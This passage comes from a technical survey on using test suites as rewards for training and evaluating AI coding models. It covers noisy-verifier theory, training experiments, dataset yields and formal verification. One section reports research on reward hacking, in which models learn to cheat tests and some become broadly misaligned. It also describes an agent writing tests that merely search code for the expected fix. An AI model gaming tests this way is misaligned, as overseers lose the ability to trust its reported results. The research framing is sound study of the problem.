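The measurements might have missed a difference, though. On most tasks, one of the scanners reported no difference between the two patches, but a typical fix is only a few lines long, so there is little to compare. The benchmark's tests use small inputs, so they would hardly slow down even if a patch made the program much slower on large ones. The scanners also look for general warning signs and don't check whether a patch follows a particular project's conventions. METR's maintainers, who could judge that, saw better code quality in Claude Sonnet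 4.5's patches than in Claude Opus 4's.

### What reviewers can miss

People who read a patch can judge its purpose and style, but they can't easily work out what it does on every input. A maintainer reading one of the 25 Django patches without the `str()` conversion would have little reason to think of a password stored as a number. METR's reviewers had no automated tests, and they may have been less inclined to look for such faults because they knew each patch had already passed a grader.

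Maintainers have also merged faulty fixes written by people. When Shen and colleagues examined developers' patches to write their reference versions, they found that some commits labelled as security fixes did not remove the cause of the vulnerability, and they had to discard those tasks. An evaluation based only on the maintainers' decisions would have counted these patches as correct.

Reviewers also disagree with one another, as the 2018 study of Java patches found. In METR's study, current maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. Some of those rejections may reflect higher standards today, and others may be mistakes, but the two can't be distinguished with only one review per patch.

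Some faults appear only after months of use, when another developer changes a function that depends on the code or an unusual input arrives. None of these studies followed patches after a merge. The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions about old versions of their projects, so the patches they accepted will never go into daily use. To count later defects, researchers would have to track agent-written and human-written changes of similar size in the same projects and record how often developers repaired or reverted each kind.

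## Training experiments with tests as the reward

Since 2025, researchers have measured how much errors in tests harm models trained with those tests as the reward. Their results range from no detectable effect to complete collapse.

### How a test result becomes a training signal

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most open reasoning models now use. One round of training goes as follows:

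1. The model writes several programs for the same task, often eight.
2. A computer runs the tests on each program and gives it a reward, usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the program's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

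If two of the eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing program has −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. A correct program that the tests reject gets −0.58.

If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This often happens on hard tasks, so some developers reward the share of tests passed instead. But Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeLift* that most of those tests may check behaviour that already worked. On the median SWE-bench Verified task, where 51 of the 52 tests already pass, a model could score 98% by changing nothing. CodeLift gives more weight to tests that few patches pass, and it did better than both simpler rewards on software engineering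 benchmarks.

### Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when tests make random mistakes. With *r* and *f* again standing for the false rejection and false acceptance rates, the outcome depends on Youden's index, which is the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones:

*J* = (1−*r*) − *f*.

*J* is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for a coin toss. If it is negative, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones.

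The average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the theory, the share *p* of wrong programs then changes over time at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1−*p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Wrong programs die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below zero.

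In the earlier example, the suite rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. *J* is therefore 0.65 and the average reward is 0.69. Correct programs receive 0.95 on average, which gives them an advantage of +0.56, while wrong ones receive 0.30 and have an advantage of −0.84, so training improves the model.

If the suite instead rejects half of the correct programs and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, *J* is −0.1. The average reward is 0.54. Correct programs receive an average of 0.50, an advantage of −0.08, and wrong ones receive 0.60, an advantage of +0.12, so each round of training makes the model slightly worse.

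Rad and colleagues checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping some test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
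| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero fits the theory well. The theory also predicts that when *J* is positive, errors only slow learning down, so a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed to reach the same result. The experiment can't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. The final scores also differed between the two rows with a *J* of 0.3, where false acceptance lowered the score slightly more than false rejection did.

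### Random errors and persistent ones

In April 2026, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that random errors in up to about 15% of verdicts did little harm. In a revised version, they cover higher rates but do not claim a general threshold. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises from MBPP. With accurate verdicts, the model's average test score on 90 other exercises reached 0.890. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by two. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval at the 20% rate running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

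In these runs, each error inverted the verdicts for a whole group of programs, which reversed every advantage in the group. At a 20% error rate, four groups in five move the model in the right direction and one moves it in the opposite direction, so the average update is 60% as strong as with perfect tests. Scores fell more when errors affected programs individually. At an error rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, although that figure comes from just two runs.

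Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time an exercise came up, so the errors tended to cancel out over training. They note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots, which real tests have. Django's tests, for example, always accept a patch without the `str()` conversion, so a model trained on that task would be wrongly rewarded each time it left the conversion out.

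### The leaky-suite experiment

In the July 2026 experiment behind *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang studied persistent errors by comparing two sets of five training runs, each run 400 steps long. Both sets used the same model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and amount of computing. They differed only in their tests. One set used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task.

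Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on. Before collecting the data, Zhang had preregistered the main comparison and the largest loss that would count as harmless, 1.5 percentage points.

The models trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. During training, the models with the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward. Their extra reward therefore came from easier tests, not greater ability.

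The final scoring used the same kind of tests as the stricter runs, so any bias should have favoured those runs. The gap between the runs was small, but training itself raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data do not rule out, would be about a third of the benefit.

The two sets of tests also differed less in quality than their sizes suggest. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were wrong (47.6%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%). In the other cases, the extra tests were mistaken, used inputs that the task did not allow, enforced a different convention or timed out, or the cause remained unclear. The runs that used the extra tests therefore had errors in their rewards too.

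The undeserved rewards were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Zhang could identify these tasks before training by generating 16 programs per task with the untrained model and running them through both suites. On the 77 tasks flagged this way, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the undeserved rewards.

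Training had a chance to reinforce bad code, because in about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests. Yet the share of programs that passed the tests but failed the extra ones did not grow over the 400 steps. Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. The untrained models produced the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 were different, so there was no single trick to learn.

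Two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results. New runs of 800 steps on both also showed no growth, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of about four points. All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks are short functions. Larger models, or agents working on longer tasks, might find weaknesses that these models could not.

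### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found much worse effects in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models with a checker that gave full reward to correct answers but also rewarded any answer containing a particular word.

The result depended on which word the checker wrongly rewarded. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" usually came before ordinary step-by-step working, which did no harm, but once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned the reward and training stopped improving the model. Answers containing "python" tended to include code followed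 by made-up output, so rewarding the word also reinforced a bad way of solving the problem.

Youden's index does not predict this collapse, because the checker accepted every correct answer and *J* therefore could not fall below zero. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here a wrong answer passed if it contained the word. The model could learn to use the word, and the habit that came with it spread to problems it would otherwise have solved.

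A low false acceptance rate at the start of training did not protect against bad results either. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the accepted range to one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training ended worse, apparently because the model learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

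False rejections were less harmful in these experiments because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and still improved, though later. Using a correct checker at one step in ten mostly repaired the training runs that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

These results are compatible with Zhang's. Each weak MBPP suite accepted different mistakes, so no single habit worked on all of them, whereas the word worked on every arithmetic problem. Real test suites for larger projects could resemble either situation. Yu and colleagues suspected that training encourages a habit of fixing only the reported case, which might let incorrect changes pass the tests on many tasks.

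There is also some evidence that ordinary weak tests harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through training when contest problems with weak tests were added to the training data. It concludes that accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones can both cause a model to settle on poor solutions or collapse. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

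### Training on tasks from real repositories

Coding agents train on longer tasks built from GitHub issues. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, one collection of these tasks. Two language models flagged test assertions that might be unfair, then wrote alternative fixes to see whether the tests rejected them. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that the models judged reasonable.

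Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves because they seem too hard, but many of these tasks have unfair tests. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests were unfair for 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved.

The researchers then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on either the 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs of each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping only the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. When every patch in a group fails, the group has no effect on the model, so those tasks had mostly wasted computing time. The unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved did affect it, and about a fifth of the groups that provided any training signal came from them. In those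 groups, one correct patch could earn a higher reward than another because of a detail that was not in the issue.

Wrong patches also passed, making up about 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches did not detectably change the final scores. This is only weak evidence that false acceptance is harmless, because the other three-quarters still earned rewards. SWE-bench Verified also accepts many wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer of them might not score much higher.

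Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a benefit from stronger tests. In 5,351 (30%) of the 17,861 training tasks they checked from three collections, a plausible wrong patch written from the issue alone earned full reward. When they strengthened weak tests, the model did better on held-out tasks, even though it appeared to master fewer training tasks. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these comparisons used single runs, so chance could account for part of the difference.

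Training with imperfect tests can still raise a model's performance substantially. Before improving any data, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 tasks with their original issues and tests, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

Better tests have also improved training on contest problems. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compares training on 16 original tests per problem with training on 16 newly generated ones. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose more with the new tests. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), generating tests from faulty programs and selecting a varied set of tests each raised LiveCodeBench results by about 1.5%.

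### Models that exploit tests deliberately

Most of the wrong programs described so far look like honest attempts. A model can also learn to get the reward without trying to solve the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tasks graded by scripts, in which the models' rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

Cheating rates during training can be much higher when the setup makes cheating possible. In one experiment, two of eight models began to cheat during reinforcement learning alone. In another, a small model ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts and honestly solved only 1.2% of the problems. Researchers built these experiments to study cheating, so the figures do not show how common it is in ordinary training. Zhang searched the wrongly rewarded MBPP programs for signs of cheating and found none.

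Learning to cheat on tests may also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showing that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become broadly misaligned, behaving badly in situations unrelated to programming. Zhang also cites a study in which the cheating rate fell to 3% under a correct reward but the underlying ability remained, so good test results would not reveal it. Mistakes that weak tests miss may not have the same effect, because the model is not cheating, but Zhang's experiment did not examine this.

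### Why trying again until the tests pass has a ceiling

Developers can also use tests without training the model, by having it write new programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that tests that accept incorrect programs limit this method, however much computing time is available. Repeated attempts make a pass more likely but do not change the probability that a passing program is correct.

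If a model solves a task correctly on 30% of its attempts, and the tests reject 5% of correct programs and accept 30% of wrong ones, then by the formula given earlier a passing program is correct 58% of the time. With unlimited attempts the model will always find a program that passes, but the chance that that program is correct stays at 58%. A model that is right on 65% of its first attempts does better without tests than the first model does with them.

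Repeated attempts can lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. With the same tests and one attempt per task, the tests accept a correct program on 43% of tasks and a wrong one on 17%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 59% and 41%, because most of the extra passes come from hard tasks, where a passing program is usually wrong. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the model should stop after two attempts.

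Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs and the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to judge them. Accepted programs were more often wrong when they came from weaker models, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models zero. The wrong programs that passed also followed instructions about naming and comments less well than the correct ones.

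The models in that study are now old, but the ceiling applies to any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass the tests. It also affects training data built by keeping only the attempts that pass, such as the data for SWE-agent-LM-32B. Sampling more attempts produces more data, but only better tests or a better model can reduce the share of wrong programs in it.

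## How much programming work has tests strong enough to use as rewards

Training on test results requires tasks whose tests are good enough that a patch that passes them is usually correct. About a tenth of pull requests in public projects seem to qualify, with a plausible range of 4% to 33%. Nobody has directly measured how much programming work meets this condition, so the estimate is based on researchers' counts of how many pull requests they could turn into training tasks, how many projects have tests, and how many code changes come with new tests.

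### From 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-rebench V2*, a collection of training tasks in 20 programming languages, and recorded how many pull requests remained after each filtering stage.

| Stage | Pull requests | Share of previous stage | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from GitHub | 29,511,758 | | 145,306 |
| Change a test file | 8,593,722 | 29.1% | 101,958 |
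| Also have a linked issue | 805,598 | 9.4% | 50,797 |
| Come from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72.5% | 21,692 |
| Tests run, and at least one goes from fail to pass | 41,349 | 7.1% | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 79.9% | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97.1% | 3,617 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The first filter, whether a pull request changed a test file, is the most informative about testing in practice, and only 29% of pull requests passed it. The researchers identified test files by looking for "test" or "e2e" in the path. This method counts pull requests that only rename a variable in a test, and it misses tests in the same file as the code, which are common in Rust.

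The next filter removed nine in ten of the pull requests with tests because they had no linked issue. Developers often fix something without filing an issue first, so this loss has little to do with testing. Badertdinov and colleagues later made over 120,000 more tasks from pull requests without issues, in the repositories they had already installed, and used a model to write the descriptions. These tasks are less reliable, and 23% of the 509 descriptions checked revealed details of the solution.

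The largest loss came when an AI agent tried to install the projects and run their tests, which left only 7% of the candidates. The agent had one attempt per repository, on a recent version, and the researchers reused its installation instructions for all of that repository's tasks. The agent succeeded on about one repository in five. It sometimes chose the wrong compiler version or missed a system library, and some projects needed passwords for private package servers. More attempts would have helped, since on 103 tasks that people had already set up by hand, the best agent succeeded on 27% at the first attempt and 63% within ten.

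A pull request also dropped out at this stage if its tests ran but none went from failing to passing. The published counts do not separate these cases from failed installations, so it is hard to tell how many of the 583,809 candidates had useful tests.

### Why other collections have different yields

Other teams started from similar material and kept between 8% and 76% of it. The original *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used only Python projects, while *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) covered 11 languages and *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covered 10. The largest collection is *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba.

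| Collection | Candidates | Tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 153,400 | 21,336 | 13.9% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 583,809 | 32,079 | 5.5% |
| SWE-Bench++ | 137,048 | 11,133 | 8.1% |
| SWE-Compass | about 50,000 | about 4,000 working environments | 8% |
| SWE-Factory | 671 | 269 | 40.1% |
| SWE-Universe | about 1 million | 717,122 | 75.9% |

Most of this variation comes from the tools that install the software. From the same issues, *SWE-Factory* produced 269 tasks with one language model, and 225 and 232 with two others. For SWE-Compass, automatic installation worked for about 2% of candidates, and 30 experts who read the error logs raised that to 8%. In *SWE-Bench++*, a new tool produced 2.4 times as many working environments as an older one from the same 2,377 Python pull requests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that better tools raised installation success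 from 16.5% to 57.2%.

Programming language also affects how often a working environment can be built. *SWE-Bench++* produced one for 41% of Python and Go candidates but 9.5% of C candidates. C build tools are harder to reconstruct, so the gap isn't evidence that C projects have worse tests.

SWE-Universe's yield is high partly because its agent could keep revising its setup after each failure. The agent could also write a new test when the developers' tests were hard to run, so some of the 717,122 tasks rely on tests the agent wrote. Some of the tests it tried to write searched the source code for the text of the expected fix instead of running the program. The pipeline used the same language model to detect and reject such scripts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining tests do not match their task descriptions.

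These yields don't measure the share of programming work with strong tests. Filters for licences, popularity and linked issues remove many well-tested changes. They also favour active projects, which may have better tests than ordinary code. The remaining tasks have tests that fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch, but this doesn't show whether they give the right result on other patches.

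### Tests that run but do not fit the task

In the Arctic-SWE project, Liu and colleagues checked how many of 21,099 Python tasks from three released collections, including SWE-rebench V2, were fit for training. They first reran the tests with and without the reference patch, which eliminated 3,238 tasks. In 1,652 of these, or 7.8% of all the tasks checked, the reference patch failed the tests meant to confirm it. Some of these failures may come from outside packages that changed after the collections appeared, a problem Badertdinov and colleagues warn about. Another 391 tasks had no usable test of the issue, and in 126 the reference patch could not be applied to the code. The other 1,069 lacked a working environment, used test tools that the researchers' software could not read, or gave no reliable measurement.

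For each of the remaining 17,861 tasks, an AI judge then wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the reference, and scored them with the program that would compute the training reward.

| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
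| Reference patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Judge's error | 56 | 0.3% |
| Kept | 7,500 | 42.0% |

The judge kept 1,233 of the 7,500 only after rewriting the issue to mention something that the tests required.

One of the weakest tests came from the image library Pillow. A user reported that the function for inverting an image crashed on pictures containing only black and white pixels. The test calls the function on such a picture and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the picture unchanged earns full reward. A test from Microsoft's Azure Linux agent was too strict. A user had complained that the agent's help text left out an option. The judge's patch added the option but got no reward, because the test also required the function that prints the text to return it instead.

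The 42% reflects a strict standard, which rejects a task if even one wrong patch passes its tests. Tests that accept an occasional wrong patch can still be useful for training, as the experiments in the previous section showed. If those tasks count as usable, the share rises to 72%. But the judge may also have missed some weak tests, because it may not have found every wrong patch that passes.

The judge kept 59% of the runnable tasks from R2E-Gym, another of the three collections, but only 33.5% of those from SWE-rebench V2. Many of the rejected tasks can be repaired. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks where a wrong patch had passed.

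### Projects with tests, and how much code the tests run

Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026) examined 10,000 repositories in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, chosen at random from about 116,000 that were active in 2026 and had at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 35.5% had a directory called "tests" and 30.0% had one called "test". These figures don't give the total share with tests, because some repositories may have both directories and others keep their tests elsewhere. In the SWE-rebench V2 data, 70% of repositories had at least one pull request that changed a test file. Most active, popular repositories therefore probably have some tests, but the millions of less popular ones may be different.

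Some fields do much less automated testing. *Characterizing Open-Source Video Games from a Software Engineering Perspective* (2026) found automated tests in only 36 of 491 game projects (7.3%). Tests for scientific programs often run little of the code. *Exploring Sustainability in Scientific Software through Code Quality & Test Coverage Metrics* (2026) found a median line coverage of 21%.

Test coverage varies even among widely used tools. *CFIghter* (2025), a study of security protections for C programs, measured coverage for four packages of basic Linux commands. The tests for coreutils, which includes commands for copying and listing files, ran 75% of its lines of code. Coverage for the other three packages was between 42% and 50%.

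Older studies report higher average coverage, but mostly for projects that publish their figures, which are likely to be better tested. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) looked for coverage figures in 50 projects and found a mean of 65.6% among 14 mature ones. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) reported that 77% of the deep-learning projects it examined displayed no coverage figure.

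There is much less evidence about private code. The best available is *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023), which asked roughly 280 developers in finance, health, communications and other fields about their current project. Of these, 31.7% had no coverage figure, 32% reported coverage of 60% or less, 25% reported 61% to 80%, and 11.6% reported more than 80%. These figures are self-reported, and people who answer a survey about testing may care about it more than most. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) describes a company team that kept coverage at 95% for four years, and contrasts this with an average of 74% to 76% in a 2018 study of 47 projects.

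The mutation experiments showed that tests can run a line without checking what it does. High coverage therefore does not show that tests are strong enough to serve as rewards, although low coverage is good evidence that they are too weak.

### Changes that arrive with tests

A project may have thousands of tests and still have none for the behaviour that a new patch is meant to add. For training, how often developers add or change tests along with the code therefore matters more than how many tests the project has.

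The 29% in SWE-rebench V2 is the broadest figure. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) found nearly the same share, 28%, among small, self-contained pull requests in popular Python projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60% of 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories changed test code, whether or not a coding agent had taken part. The study included only repositories with at least ten pull requests made with an agent and ten made without, which favours busy projects. The same team's earlier study, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026), covered four languages and found tests in 40.0% of 3,122 human pull requests.

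The choice of pull requests explains part of the spread. Milanese and colleagues counted only merged ones, while the broader collections probably include many small edits and documentation changes that need no tests. Bug fixes need tests more, but often lack them too. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 61 Java projects. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits included any change to tests.

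Even when a change comes with tests, they may not run the new code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests written by AI agents. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests. The researchers ran the test suites for merged pull requests that did both. On average, the existing and new tests together ran 86% of the lines the agent had added or changed in Java, but only 35% in Python.

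The Python agents usually wrote new tests, but these often covered other parts of the program. Error-handling code was the least tested in both languages, with more than 80% of its lines never run. The Python results come from 34 repositories that use agents heavily, so they may not be typical.

### Kinds of work and their oracles

Whether programmers can write a strong test depends largely on whether they have a source of right answers, which is easier to find for some kinds of work than for others.

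| Kind of work | Source of right answers | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Porting or rebuilding a program | The existing program, on any input | Whether its behaviour was right to begin with |
| Restructuring code | The previous version | Whether the new structure is better |
| Making code faster | The previous version and a clock | Speed on inputs outside the benchmark |
| Fixing bugs | The reported case, and the old version for everything else | Related cases that nobody reported |
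| Adding features | Whatever the request specifies | Everything it leaves open |
| User interfaces | Scripts that click and type | Appearance and ease of use |
| Infrastructure | Whether the system builds and starts | Behaviour under real load, or across several services |
| Design and documentation | People's judgement | Almost everything |

Ports have the best oracle, because a tester can generate any number of inputs and compare the two programs' outputs. To check a port of the delivery-fee function from the section on mutation testing, a tester could compare old and new fees for every order from 0 to 10,000, with and without membership. A port that passed would count as correct even though it reproduced the bug that charges members who spend exactly 50. The method gets harder when a program depends on the time, random numbers or a network.

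Optimisation is nearly as easy to check, since the output should stay the same while the running time falls. The reward still needs realistic inputs, because otherwise a model could speed up the benchmark by storing its answers in advance. Timings also vary from run to run, so small improvements are hard to confirm.

A bug report usually gives one input and says what is wrong with the result. That is enough for a fail-to-pass test, but someone has to work out the general rule before writing tests for related cases. Tests for new features often can't start on the old code because they call functions that don't exist yet. Many pipelines discard such tasks, as SWE-bench did. *SWE-Bench++* treats some of these failures as a sign that the feature is missing and keeps the task. It classed 30.7% of a sample of its tasks as new features. Counting requests instead of code changes, the share was 38.5%,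 compared with about 9% in the original SWE-bench. When tests rely on unstated details, its pipeline adds the missing names to the description as hints.

Current collections only partly cover interfaces and infrastructure. SWE-Bench++ leaves tasks centred on visual interfaces to future work. SWE-rebench V2 requires each project to run in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services or an external database. SWE-Compass includes some infrastructure tasks, made by removing or replacing packages in a working configuration until it no longer built. A model has to repair the configuration, and whether it then builds gives a clear result. SWE-Compass has no such check for questions about how code works, so it uses models to write a checklist of key points and to grade the answer against it, which makes the reward depend on the grader's judgement.

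The dataset that Dipongkor and colleagues used, which contains 7,191 Python pull requests by coding agents, gives a rough idea of how common these kinds of work are. Of the pull requests, 32% add features, 25% fix bugs and 19% change documentation. Another 10% concern builds, automation and routine upkeep, 6% restructure code and 6% add or change tests. Fewer than 1% are mainly about speed. The dataset does not count ports separately.

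Bug fixes, restructuring and optimisation, where the old program's behaviour helps determine the expected results, make up 32% of the pull requests. Including new features raises the share to 64%, and including test-writing, which a grader can check by running the new tests on faulty code, raises it to 70%. So even if people wrote thorough tests wherever they could, perhaps three in ten of these pull requests would still lack a good automatic reward. The proportions may differ for work by people.

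### An estimate

The estimate is the product of three shares. It covers pull requests in public projects, including those whose software current tools can't install, because better tools can recover them.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change tests | 29% | 40% | 60% |
| Of those, share with a test that goes from fail to pass | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Of those, share whose tests fit the task | 34% | 42% | 72% |
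| **Pull requests with tests strong enough to use** | **4%** | **10%** | **33%** |

The first row uses the SWE-rebench V2 count, the study of four languages and the study of Java projects. In the second row, the low value is SWE-Factory's yield, which is probably too low for its projects because failed installations lower it. The high value is SWE-Universe's yield. Failed installations lower that yield too, but tests written by the agent raise it. The middle value of 60% is an assumption. Both yields come from pull requests with linked issues. Other pull requests may include more restructuring, which often has no test that should go from fail to pass.

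The third row comes from the Arctic-SWE audit. Its low value is the share of runnable SWE-rebench V2 tasks that the judge kept, its middle value is the share kept from all three collections, and its high value also counts tests that accept some wrong patches. The high value in every row is about twice the low one, so the three inputs contribute about equally to the gap between 4% and 33%.

The third input is the least certain. It rests on one model's verdicts about Python tasks, and nobody has repeated the audit on a random sample of pull requests in other languages. If only 20% of tests fitted their tasks, the middle estimate would fall from 10% to 5%. Including the tests that Liu and colleagues strengthened would make 69% of the runnable tasks usable and raise the middle estimate to 17%.

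The result does not apply directly to all programming work. Most code in companies is private, and the 2023 survey is too small and indirect to show whether that code has better or worse tests. Counting pull requests also gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month's work on a new feature. If larger tasks leave more to judgement, adequate tests cover a smaller share of working hours than of pull requests.

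Even if only a tenth of the 29.5 million pull requests were usable, they would provide about 3 million tasks, while Liu and colleagues trained their models on 7,500. Current training is therefore unlikely to run out of tested bug fixes in popular languages. The shortage is in interfaces, large systems and design, where collecting more pull requests would not provide the missing way to check whether the work is correct.

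## Formal specifications and proofs compared with tests

A formal proof can establish that a program behaves correctly on every input it may receive. It requires a specification, which defines the correct behaviour mathematically, and a checker, which confirms that the code meets it. For the delivery-fee function from the section on mutation testing, the specification could be:

*For every total of 0 or more, the fee is 0 if the customer is a member and the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise.*

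A verifier combines the code and the specification into a logical formula and checks whether any allowed input makes them disagree, instead of running the code on sample orders. The faulty function charges members 5 unless their total is above 50, while the specification requires a fee of 0 from 50 upwards. A program called a solver looks for a total that is at least 50 but not above 50. It finds 50, which reveals the bug that the three tests missed despite reaching complete coverage. After the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, the verifier accepts the function because no total is both at least 50 and below 50.

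As with the expected results of a test, the programmer has to take the specification from the shop's rule and not from the code.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses solvers in this way. The solvers often need hints, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned the logic behind such hints. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), someone writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Writing the proof can take far more work than writing the program. The proof that the CompCert compiler is correct is eight times as long as the compiler.

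Language models can now do much of the proof writing. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if they write nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Interactive proofs have the same kind of soundness, which fixed test suites lack. A program that violates the specification has practically no chance of passing, however many attempts the model makes.

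### Between example tests and proofs

Zlib is a widely used format for compressed data. In any program that implements it, decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. Developers can check this in several ways.

| Method | What it does | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Example test | Compresses and decompresses the word "hello" | One |
| Property-based testing | Generates random files and checks that each comes back unchanged | Often hundreds or thousands |
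| Fuzzing | Feeds the program altered files and watches for crashes | Often millions |
| Proof | Derives the requirement from the code | All that the theorem allows |

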